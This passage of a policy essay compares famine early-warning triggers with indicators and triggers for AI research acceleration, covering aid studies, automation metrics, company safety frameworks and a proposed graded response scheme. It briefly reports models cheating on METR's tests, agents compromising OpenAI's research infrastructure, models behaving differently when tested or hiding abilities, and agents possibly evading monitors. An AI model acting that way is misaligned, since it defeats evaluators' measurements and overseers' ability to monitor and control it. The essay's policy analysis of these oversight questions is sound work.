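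It also matters who controls the condition. In 2022 the condition was a halt in aid, which donors could prevent by paying. In Baidoa in 2026 it was the weather, so the better outcome on flooding was luck and is not evidence of whether the aid worked. Reporting both cases as "Famine warned of, no Famine found" would hide this difference. The IPC made the Baidoa warning easier to judge by naming the condition in September and reporting in November that it had not been met.

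### Evidence on the value of acting early

A good test of early action compares people who receive help early with similar people who receive the same help later, but few studies do this. The World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash* notes that there is little scientific evidence on early relief, even though the case for it seems intuitive.

The closest test of acting early in a slow-onset crisis is a randomised trial in Niger, run during a severe drought and reported in *The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025). One group received large transfers, triggered by satellite data, before the lean season, the months when food from the last harvest runs low. Another received the usual aid during the lean season, and a third received smaller payments all year. The early group did better than the lean-season group, economically and psychologically, before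 and during the lean season. Afterwards the difference disappeared, and early payment had no detectable effect on livelihoods. The trial supports paying early to reduce suffering, but not the common claim that early aid protects families' livelihoods.

For *Does Anticipatory Cash Transfers Help?*, Niazi, Poudel and colleagues (2026) followed 1,635 households in Baidoa district, Somalia, through three rounds of interviews in 2024 and 2025. They compared changes among households that received cash before a drought with changes among those that did not, weighting the two groups to make them more alike. By the second round, food consumption scores had improved by 33 percentage points and crop losses had fallen by 7 points. The food gains later faded, but the reduction in migration grew from 5 points to 12. They found no significant effect on livestock deaths.

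FAO (2025) reports similar benefits from what appears to be the same programme, which paid 2,400 households, and adds that lump sums prevented livestock losses better than monthly instalments. The cash was not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in ways that the weighting missed. More importantly, the comparison is between cash and no cash, so it shows that cash helped people in a drought but not that it helped more by arriving early.

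In 2020 the UN sent cash to about 23,000 households in Bangladesh shortly before a sudden flood peaked, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *The importance of being timely in climate disaster response*. *The importance of being early*, by Pople, Hill and colleagues, found that recipients lost fewer assets and were still better off three months later, and that receiving the money even a day earlier helped. But a drought, unlike a flood peak, doesn't give people a definite date to prepare for. OCHA supported the scheme and helped fund the research, as the version published in 2026 states.

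None of these studies measured deaths, so the claim that early action saves lives is an inference. Hunger, disease and displacement lead to deaths, and aid that reduces them should reduce deaths too. This inference is persuasive, but it doesn't show how many lives are saved per dollar.

The evidence on cost consists mostly of unit prices. In *Early humanitarian action can save lives, money*, Lieberman (2021) reports a CERF official's estimate that a new borehole in Somalia costs $75,000, while trucking water for three months costs about $94,000, each for 3,000 people. The saving depends more on how long the borehole lasts than on the accuracy of any one forecast. If the borehole served for only one dry season, it would be cheaper on average only when the chance of needing trucks was above 80 percent (75 / 94). If it worked for five seasons, that threshold would drop to 16 percent, leaving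 aside repairs.

Donors want stronger evidence before they pay for more schemes, but researchers need schemes to study to produce that evidence, a problem Shirin Merola of WFP described to Lieberman.

### No-regret actions and phased commitments

A "no-regret" action is worth its cost even if the forecast is wrong. A repaired well is useful in a wet year, and vaccinated goats are less likely to fall ill whether or not it rains. Cash for poor families is close to no-regret, because they will spend it on something they need, though the money could have done more good elsewhere. Emergency water trucks sent to a place with full wells are mostly a waste. "Low-regret" would usually be a more accurate term, since money spent on a well can't be spent on a clinic.

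Agencies can take such actions on weak forecasts and wait for stronger ones before taking the rest. A phased commitment works the same way. Donors promise the whole sum at the start but release it in stages as the evidence gets stronger. OCHA's Somali plan allows for several tranches. According to Seyffer and colleagues, the Red Cross in Zimbabwe uses two triggers. One is a forecast of El Niño or La Niña, and the other is a FEWS NET projection of Phase 4, which starts the actions aimed at food shortages.

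A made-up example shows what phasing can save. Suppose an agency receives ten early warnings, four of which turn into droughts, and a full response costs $20 million:

| Approach | Total cost | Droughts with a full response |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in full on every early warning | $200 million | 4 of 4 |
| Pay $4 million on each warning and $16 million on confirmation | $104 million | 4 of 4 |
| The same, but the second forecast misses one drought | $88 million | 3 of 4 |

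Phasing nearly halves the cost if the second forecast is accurate. If that forecast fails to predict a drought, the people affected get only the first $4 million. Waiting for it also delays the rest of the money, so the first tranche should pay for whatever takes longest, such as drilling, signing contracts and registering recipients. Cash can come later because agencies can send it quickly once they have a list of names.

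Donors have to commit to the later money. If they reconsider at each stage whether to fund the scheme, it becomes another series of appeals, each with a chance to delay. The agreement should state in advance which evidence releases the next tranche, which evidence cancels it and when someone will check.

Baidoa in 2026 would have suited this approach. The displaced people there needed food and treatment for malnutrition whether or not it flooded, so donors had no reason to hold back money for those needs. They could have set aside a second sum for boats, shelter and cholera treatment, and tied its release to rainfall and river forecasts. In November, when the severe flooding had not happened, they could have moved the second sum elsewhere without reducing the first.

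## Choosing indicators of AI acceleration

Drought plans use triggers based on figures that analysts have collected for years, such as rainfall and the share of people short of food. The figures on AI acceleration are much newer, and companies and outside evaluators have not agreed on what to count. The candidates do fall into a rough order, though, much as hunger, malnutrition and deaths do:

| Type of indicator | Examples | Timing relative to a faster pace of progress | Nearest famine equivalent |
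|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Computing power, spending on AI agents | Leads | Rainfall |
| Capability | The length of task an AI can finish, skill at judging research proposals | Leads, if companies use the ability | Harvests and food prices |
| Automation of research | The share of research work that AI does | Leads slightly | Food consumption |
| Pace of progress | The yearly rise in test scores | Measures it directly, but late | Malnutrition |
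| Harm | Accidents, misuse, AI systems evading controls | Lags | Deaths |

The order is looser than in a famine because capability is both a cause and a result of research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls the trend in capability "intrinsically a lagging metric", since nobody can observe an ability until a model has it. But a model that is good at research today may speed up next year's research, so its test scores can be an early sign of further acceleration as well as a late sign of past acceleration.

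### Inputs

OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), put the median researcher's use in mid-August at more than $600 a day at list prices. By October it was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents were then running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. The two reports may count usage slightly differently, but use clearly grew fast.

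Spending is easy to measure and changes early, but it measures effort, which can be wasted. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already improved the record many times, and METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. It then gave agents large budgets and looked for the level of spending at which a person with the same money would have done as well. That level was between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model, and above it a person would have achieved more than the agent for the same money.

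Two of the older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR reran the final versions they produced. The apparent gains had come from random variation in training times. A company could have reported the models' spending as a sign of automated research, even though it produced no research progress. These results, which METR published in July, predate the agents behind OpenAI's October figures, so they are weak evidence of how well current agents would do.

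### What agents can do

OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates how often agents complete, without anyone stepping in, the research tasks that staff give them. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

These tasks come from people's daily work, which makes them more relevant than most tests, but the mix of tasks changes over time. Suppose agents succeed at 50 percent of routine tasks and 14 percent of hard ones. If a quarter of delegated tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 23 percent. If researchers learn what agents are good at and 89 percent of delegated tasks are routine, the rate is 46 percent, with no improvement in the agents. A shift that large is unlikely, but OpenAI accepts that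 the mix did change, and a smaller shift could explain part of the rise. Changes in the mix can also lower the success rate, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex inference-coding tasks, which involve writing the software that runs finished models. If research needs both kinds of work, inference coding will limit its speed.

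A higher success rate need not mean faster research, because someone has to check the results. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends an hour checking what comes back, and does the task herself if the agent has failed. Her average time is:

1 hour + (failure rate × 3 hours)

At March's success rate, this comes to 3.3 hours, longer than doing the task herself. At October's rate, it comes to 2.6 hours, a saving of about 13 percent. The success rate doubled, but she went only from losing a little time to saving a little. She would save far more if checking took ten minutes.

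Success rates also cannot exceed 100 percent, so a rate of 46 percent can double only once more. If the odds of success keep multiplying by the same factor as they did between March and October, the rate will go from 46 to 71 percent, then 87, then 95. The gains in percentage points would shrink even though the odds were growing steadily. A trigger that requires the rate to double could not be met once the rate passed 50 percent, just as the agents were becoming most useful.

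METR's task-length test avoids that ceiling in principle, because task length has no upper limit. METR gives models tasks that it has timed people on, and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. But METR has few long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so one extra success changes the pass rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newsletter Understanding AI gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the estimated task length. METR (2026) acknowledged, when it updated the test in January, that it had relatively few tasks left that the latest models could not do.

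Cheating then made the test harder still to interpret. In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it had cheated on some tasks. The result depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | About 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

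METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, so the choice of scoring rule affects the result more than most real differences between models do.

Related problems affect any test that models can learn about. A company may have trained its model on the test. METR could not rule this out for the NanoGPT contest because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains on it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use. Keeping some tasks secret helps mainly with the first problem.

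Research involves choosing which questions are worth asking as well as completing assigned tasks, and models seem weaker at choosing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models could judge which of two AI safety proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent agreement among the researchers themselves. The test used only 92 pairs of proposals, so the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent. The researchers' preferences may also be wrong, and nobody will know for years. OpenAI staff also complained in interviews about their agents' research judgement.

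### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three public measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first is the most direct attempt so far to measure the automation of AI research.

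*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its research. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Its model Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. At the top of the scale, AI works with no human involvement. One level below, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

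By August Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent, but did none of the work fully autonomously. The jump in the share it led probably makes the change look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just short of the "leads" level in February, a modest improvement could have pushed them over together, as a small rise in hunger can move a whole district from one phase to the next. Publishing the share at every level each month would help readers tell a gradual rise from a sudden one.

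Having Claude grade its own contribution is an obvious weakness, but outside raters could check a sample. It is harder to tell from the share how much AI speeds up research. Suppose the 26 percent refers to time that people would otherwise have spent, that this work now takes them no time, and that everything else takes as long as before. Research labour would then be 1.35 times as productive (1 / 0.74). If AI also halved the time for the 64 percent of work on which it collaborates but does not lead, the figure would be 2.4. The published shares are consistent with either figure, or with a lower one if checking takes up the time saved.

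A reader on Redwood Research's blog also objected that AI changes what work a company does. Staff may run hundreds of small experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, which raises AI's share of the work even though the experiments may be worth little. The opposite can also happen if AI makes a formerly impossible project routine.

Code output has the same weakness. Anthropic reported that staff were merging eight times as many lines of code as before. METR (2026) worked out what that would imply if each line were as good as the old ones. In its simplest model:

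gain in researcher output = (growth in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, an eightfold rise in code output gives a gain of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. But if AI writes code twice as long as a person would for the same task, useful output has risen only fourfold and the gain is 2. If useful output has only doubled, the gain is about 1.4. Nobody outside Anthropic can judge which estimate is closest, because they cannot read the code.

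Companies can also survey their researchers. Surveys have produced estimates of about a twofold gain in one METR study and fourfold in Anthropic's description of its Mythos Preview model. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40 percent. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, about a 1.7-fold gain. METR (2026) considers surveys useful because they are cheap, but flawed because people struggle to answer complex questions about quantities. Small samples add more uncertainty. Only 18 people answered Anthropic's question about whether Mythos Preview could soon replace a junior researcher, and 4 said it could, so the true share could be anywhere from 6 to 48 percent.

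### Whether progress is getting faster

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an attempt to measure acceleration directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the design. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free use of its models.

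The main result uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

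METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9) on the main estimate, and to about 1.3 times on the estimate for all developers. The 80 percent is an informed judgement, because no company like Anthropic has worked without AI and METR therefore had no comparison group.

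The baseline matters here as much as it did for Somalia's death toll. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, about when METR's baseline period starts, so METR's "historical rate" was already fast. Compared with the years before 2024, the recent pace at Anthropic might be more than three times as fast (1.9 × 1.9 = 3.6), though the two figures come from different versions of the index and different sets of models.

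A measure of pace also lags, as a mortality survey does, because METR's figure is an average over about a year. If the pace had risen steadily from the old rate in October 2025, an average of 1.9 times that rate would put it at 2.8 times by October 2026. The current pace is probably lower, because METR thinks part of the acceleration came in late 2025 and had other causes. But the same average could come from a pace that is still rising or from one that levelled off months ago, and these call for different responses.

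Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors by itself, less than a year away. METR reported finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. Work without clear answers may prove to be the bottleneck, and these measurements cover it least well.

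### Harm

Harm is the indicator that would persuade the most people, but it appears last. For example, on 20 July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down part of the system it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The incident gave the company an obvious reason to act, which a gradual rise in spending or test scores seldom does.

Serious incidents are too rare to show a trend, so companies can count near misses instead. Anthropic examined more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that its live monitoring had blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. A rise in these numbers could mean that agents are behaving worse, that there are more agents, or that Anthropic has made the monitors stricter. The numbers would fall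 if agents learned to evade the monitors.

### Who holds the data

Nearly all of this information comes from inside the AI companies, which run the research, own the records and choose which evaluators may see them. In Somalia, armed groups could refuse the analysts access, but neither al-Shabaab nor the government owned the survey results.

Anthropic used its right to redact METR's assessment to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated purpose was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a respectable reason. But without that evidence, readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions. METR had secured the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

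The redactions matter because companies may describe borderline results in their own favour. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version. There it gave a central estimate just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was defensible, but it did not show how close the company's estimate was to 2.

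In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR (2026) had earlier concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion of Anthropic's previous report, from February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey.

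No general law appears to require companies to publish measurements like these. OpenAI wrote in September that it and its competitors should be required to track progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly, and that it would continue to do so "even without such a requirement". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and California's SB 53, which is already in force, both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, 2026). A company could comply with both laws without publishing what share of its research AI performs or how fast its unreleased models are improving.

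What the public learns therefore depends mostly on company policy. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its own risk staff's, and to have them monitor measurements such as the automation share. That would be a real improvement on a single eleven-week visit. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, as Sudan's government withdrew from the IPC, and would have the strongest motive to withdraw when the figures were most alarming.

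### Three indicators that disagree

The IPC's analysts deal with conflicting measures by looking for the explanation that best fits all the evidence. A panel reviewing AI acceleration in late 2026 could have started with these three:

| Indicator | Reading | Taken alone, it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research led by Claude | Under 1 percent in February, 26 percent in August | A steep rise in automation |
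| Pace of improvement at Anthropic, from METR | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Marked acceleration |
| Best score by any company's model, from Epoch AI | A straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year | No acceleration |

The panel should first check whether the indicators cover the same period. METR's faster period begins in October 2025, so a line fitted mostly to earlier models would barely reflect it. The indicators also cover different companies. Epoch AI's line tracks the best model from any company, and a company that is catching up can double its rate of improvement without making the best score rise any faster. The first two indicators are also not independent, because both rely on Anthropic's internal data.

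Averaging the three indicators would produce a number with no clear meaning. If all three had to agree, the slowest could block a declaration by itself, as the death rate can under a strict reading of the famine criteria. A responsible panel could say that AI was doing far more of the research at Anthropic in August than in February, and that progress there had probably sped up, by an amount that might be slight or nearly threefold. It would have to add that it could not yet tell whether the whole field had sped up. It should also say which of these judgements relied on evidence it could not publish.

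The panel could then say when it expected to know more. The best score rises 7 points in six months at the old pace and would rise 14 at double that pace. Epoch AI's figures for single models are uncertain by roughly two to four points either way, so the 7-point gap between the two paces after six months would stand out, but the 3.5-point gap after three months might not. If the true pace across all companies were only 1.4 times the old one, the gap would take 15 months to reach 7 points.

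## Setting triggers for AI acceleration, and where the famine comparison fails

Even with good data, it could take six months or more to confirm that the whole AI field has sped up. Unless governments and companies agree on a response beforehand, they will start arguing about it only after that confirmation. Researchers have proposed public triggers for AI acceleration, and the largest developers have written their own, but each developer decides for itself whether it has reached its triggers.

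### Proposals for a shared trigger

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider a period in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. They warn of a "boiling the frog" problem, in which people may never agree that something serious is happening if each advance is modest. They suggest choosing a "trigger point" in advance, such as when AI has automated half of the labour of machine learning researchers.

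To use half as a trigger, someone has to decide what it is half of, which is difficult because AI also changes what work a company does. A fixed list of the tasks researchers did in some base year, weighted by the hours they took, would avoid this problem, but it would go out of date as research changed.

MacAskill's later note, *Idea* (2026), proposes what should happen once the trigger is met. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when AI had crossed the threshold. The United States would commit in advance to pausing development of the most capable AI for a month at that point and holding an international convention. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates. Of the proposals so far, this one is closest to a famine declaration, because it turns a gradual change into a date on which governments must meet. It goes further than a famine declaration,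 which obliges nobody to act. A month is very short, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that treaties can take years to negotiate, so the convention would probably achieve little unless officials arrived with draft treaties.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also called for joint limits, proposing "pacing the frontier" through collective action by developers and governments, with details to come. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company then suggested a series of capability thresholds. At each one, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI would judge when a model reaches a threshold partly by perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text. Perplexity changes smoothly, which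 suits a gradual trend, but it does not measure how much a model speeds up research. The proposal leaves the exact threshold open.

### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all contain thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research:

| Threshold | Reached when | Planned response |
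|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Models help as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | An AI agent outperforms human research scientists, or a new model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Stronger security, full logs of critical AI development, and risk reports with outside review |
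| Google, acceleration | Use of AI has made progress "substantially" faster than historical rates | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost | The same, with still stronger security |

OpenAI calls one of its two Critical conditions a leading indicator and the other a lagging indicator. The lagging one is very slow because it requires a fivefold speed-up to last "several months". OpenAI's example of that speed-up is a new generation of models every four weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would produce about three generations and make 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it confirmed that it had reached the threshold.

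*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not defined a "generational improvement" and certifies its own compliance. It also notes that Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, not a fivefold increase. It proposes a halt once models succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months (roughly 350 working hours), with an independent body judging whether they have reached that point. The proposal would rely on METR's test, which already gives unreliable results for much shorter tasks, so it would replace an undefined threshold with one that nobody can yet measure. The case for an independent judge holds whichever indicator is used.

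Anthropic defines its threshold, a doubled pace of progress, more carefully. If gains in computing power and algorithms normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, a doubled pace would fit two years of progress into one and multiply it by 81. Anthropic stresses that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, which may not double progress. The new pace must be double both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. But the company counts a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed, so it can act on a forecast.

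It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed such a threshold. In February 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. It had already handled this doubt sensibly by promising a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. In its current policy, Anthropic accepts that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds with milder requirements may be sensible, but it sets none for research automation.

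Google sets earlier "alert thresholds", and it may test more often if progress is reducing its safety margin. It may also move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if staff judge the risk acceptable and the main threshold still distant. Moving it is reasonable when a test turns out to have been too easy, but would also let a company put off an awkward finding. Google only "aims" to inform governments, and only when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

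Companies can also rewrite the response. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stop while careless ones continue. This is a good argument for a shared rule, but it also means that companies are least likely to keep a voluntary promise to stop when the race is closest, which is when the promise would matter most.

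OpenAI has declared one of its Critical thresholds crossed, though for hacking ability, not research. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that outside experts suspected OpenAI had already crossed the threshold, after its agents compromised company systems. OpenAI still rated its newest model one level below Critical. It later announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in its next model, Astra, and in September its *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and set out stronger safeguards. Announcing the doubt first gave outsiders some warning, much as a Risk of Famine statement does. But in July nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether the threshold had been crossed.

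### Laws that wait for an incident

AI reporting laws mostly deal with events. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers. Companies have built procedures around such duties, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how staff detect, investigate and report critical incidents.

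A deadline of this kind has to run from a specific event. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. This was a large step towards automated research, but an incident deadline would not apply to it because it was not an accident or a security breach. An incident deadline also would not apply if AI's share of a company's research rose by two percentage points a month for three years.

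Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* quotes OpenAI as calling transparency about incidents and safeguards "necessary, but not sufficient", because the public also needs to know how AI is driving research inside the companies. A law could require large developers to report a few indicators on fixed dates, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Regulators could then compare the reports over time, and a company could not avoid reporting by deciding that nothing notable had happened.

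### The cost of delay

If a quantity doubles every three months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/3) during a delay of L months. For other doubling times, replace the 3. The doubling times below are illustrations, not forecasts:

| Delay | Doubling every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1.1 times | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 month | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
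| 6 months | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 11 months | 13 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 256 | 16 | 4 |

In Somalia, eleven months passed between the first warning and the declaration of famine. At the fastest rate in the table, if a government took as long to declare an AI acceleration, the quantity it was warned about would by then be thirteen times as large. By comparison, the death rate in southern and central Somalia rose about 3.6-fold from its normal level to its peak.

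The formula suits quantities without a ceiling, such as spending on AI agents or the length of the tasks they can finish, but not AI's share of research, which cannot grow thirteenfold from 26 percent. Even for task length, a thirteenfold rise does not make a model thirteen times as dangerous.

The same arithmetic shows where to put a trigger. Suppose developers need six months to build the safeguards for some level of capability, and capability doubles every three months. They have to start when capability is at a quarter of that level, or at about 8 percent if they need eleven months. If growth speeds up after they start and the doubling time falls to two months, capability rises eightfold in six months, and starting at a quarter is too late. Because these triggers are meant to catch acceleration, they need some margin for it.

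Company reporting cycles look slow by this standard. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. A change just after that date might not appear in a report for seven months, and in that time a quantity doubling every three months would grow fivefold. Anthropic promises a faster analysis for its riskiest internal models, within 30 days, but the 30 days start only when the company determines that a model poses significantly greater risks.

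### A graded scheme

Famine classification has lower phases that call for action before the worst one, and a scheme for AI could do the same. The numbers in this sketch are only examples:

| Level | Reached when | Action | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | AI leads 10 percent of a developer's research, or progress reaches 1.25 times the baseline pace | The developer reports both indicators every month | 1 year |
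| 2. Prepare | AI leads 25 percent, or progress reaches 1.5 times the baseline | Governments meet within 30 days, and the developer strengthens security and rehearses a pause | 6 months |
| 3. Restrict | AI leads 50 percent and progress reaches twice the baseline, or reviewers expect both within 6 months | The developer needs approval of its safeguards before any larger training run or unsupervised AI research | 3 months |
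| 4. Halt | The developer is at level 3 and cannot show that people can still monitor and stop its models | Training of more capable models stops while governments negotiate | 1 month |

Either indicator is enough for the first two levels, because reporting and preparation do little harm if the alarm is false. Restricting a company over a false alarm would do much more harm, so level 3 requires both. The baseline has to be a fixed period, such as the two years before October 2025. If reviewers compared each year with the one before, they would treat the previous year's acceleration as normal.

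Based on the figures for autumn 2026, Anthropic would be at level 2 on both indicators. Its pace (1.9 times) would be close to level 3, but its automation (26 percent) would be only halfway there.

A standing panel of outside experts would decide the level, and a developer, a government or a company's own staff could ask it for a review. Anthropic's policy already describes suitable reviewers, who understand how tests can mislead, have no financial interest in the company, and do not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. People in that position could check the panel's data, but the panel would still need a legal right to it.

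Once the panel announced a level, the action would follow by default, as in anticipatory action for drought. A government that wanted to wait would have to publish its reasons. Each level would also expire unless the panel renewed it, because an emergency restriction could otherwise outlast the evidence for it.

### Testing the scheme

Suppose AI's share of research rises steadily from 20 to 60 percent over four years, while progress stays at 1.3 times the baseline. The developer enters level 2 after six months and stays there, because progress never doubles. That level seems right, but the panel would have to renew it about seven times, and people might stop paying attention to it, as they did to a map of Somalia that was red every year. A trigger based only on recent change would do worse, because a rise of 2.5 points a quarter might never look alarming, even as the share tripled.

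The scheme works poorly when progress jumps suddenly. If progress runs at 1.2 times the baseline for ten months and a new internal model then raises it to 4 times for two months, the average for the year is only 1.67, which falls in level 2. Reviewers could move to level 3 based on expected progress, but only if they knew about the model. Even 30 days' notice would be slow, since at 4 times the baseline, a developer makes four months of baseline progress in that time. When a model sharply changes how a developer does research, the developer should have to notify the panel within days. A deadline like New York's 72 hours makes sense because there is a definite event to report.

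False alarms are easier to handle at the lower levels. If a developer tunes its models to the tests, progress might appear to run at 2.2 times the baseline when the pace has not changed. With AI leading only 20 percent of the research, the developer would go no higher than level 2. The panel could then run fresh tests and let the level lapse, and the improved security would still be useful. A false alarm at level 3 would be much more damaging, because it could hold up a developer's work for three months while rivals elsewhere continued, and make the next warning harder to believe.

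Of the four cases, the scheme is worst at handling a developer that withholds its data. The panel could assume the developer is one level higher than its last confirmed level until it cooperates. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company use a cautious upper estimate for models that may be hiding their abilities in tests. The panel's rule would reverse the usual effect of missing data on famine classification, where a lack of evidence kept North Gaza in Emergency. But the rule needs legal force, because a developer that had joined voluntarily could leave. A national panel also could not compel a developer in another country, and would have to rely on public signs, such as the abilities of that developer's released models.

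### Where the comparison fails

Famine has many precedents, so experts can argue about whether a death-rate threshold of 2 is too high by pointing to what happened at 1 or 3. There are no records of past AI accelerations, so the proposed thresholds of half the research labour, double the pace and five times the pace are informed guesses about where danger begins. Researchers cannot check how often each would have given a false alarm. Famine deaths are also harms by any standard, and surveyors can count them. There is no agreed level at which faster AI research becomes harmful, and a company could cross every threshold in its framework without injuring anyone.

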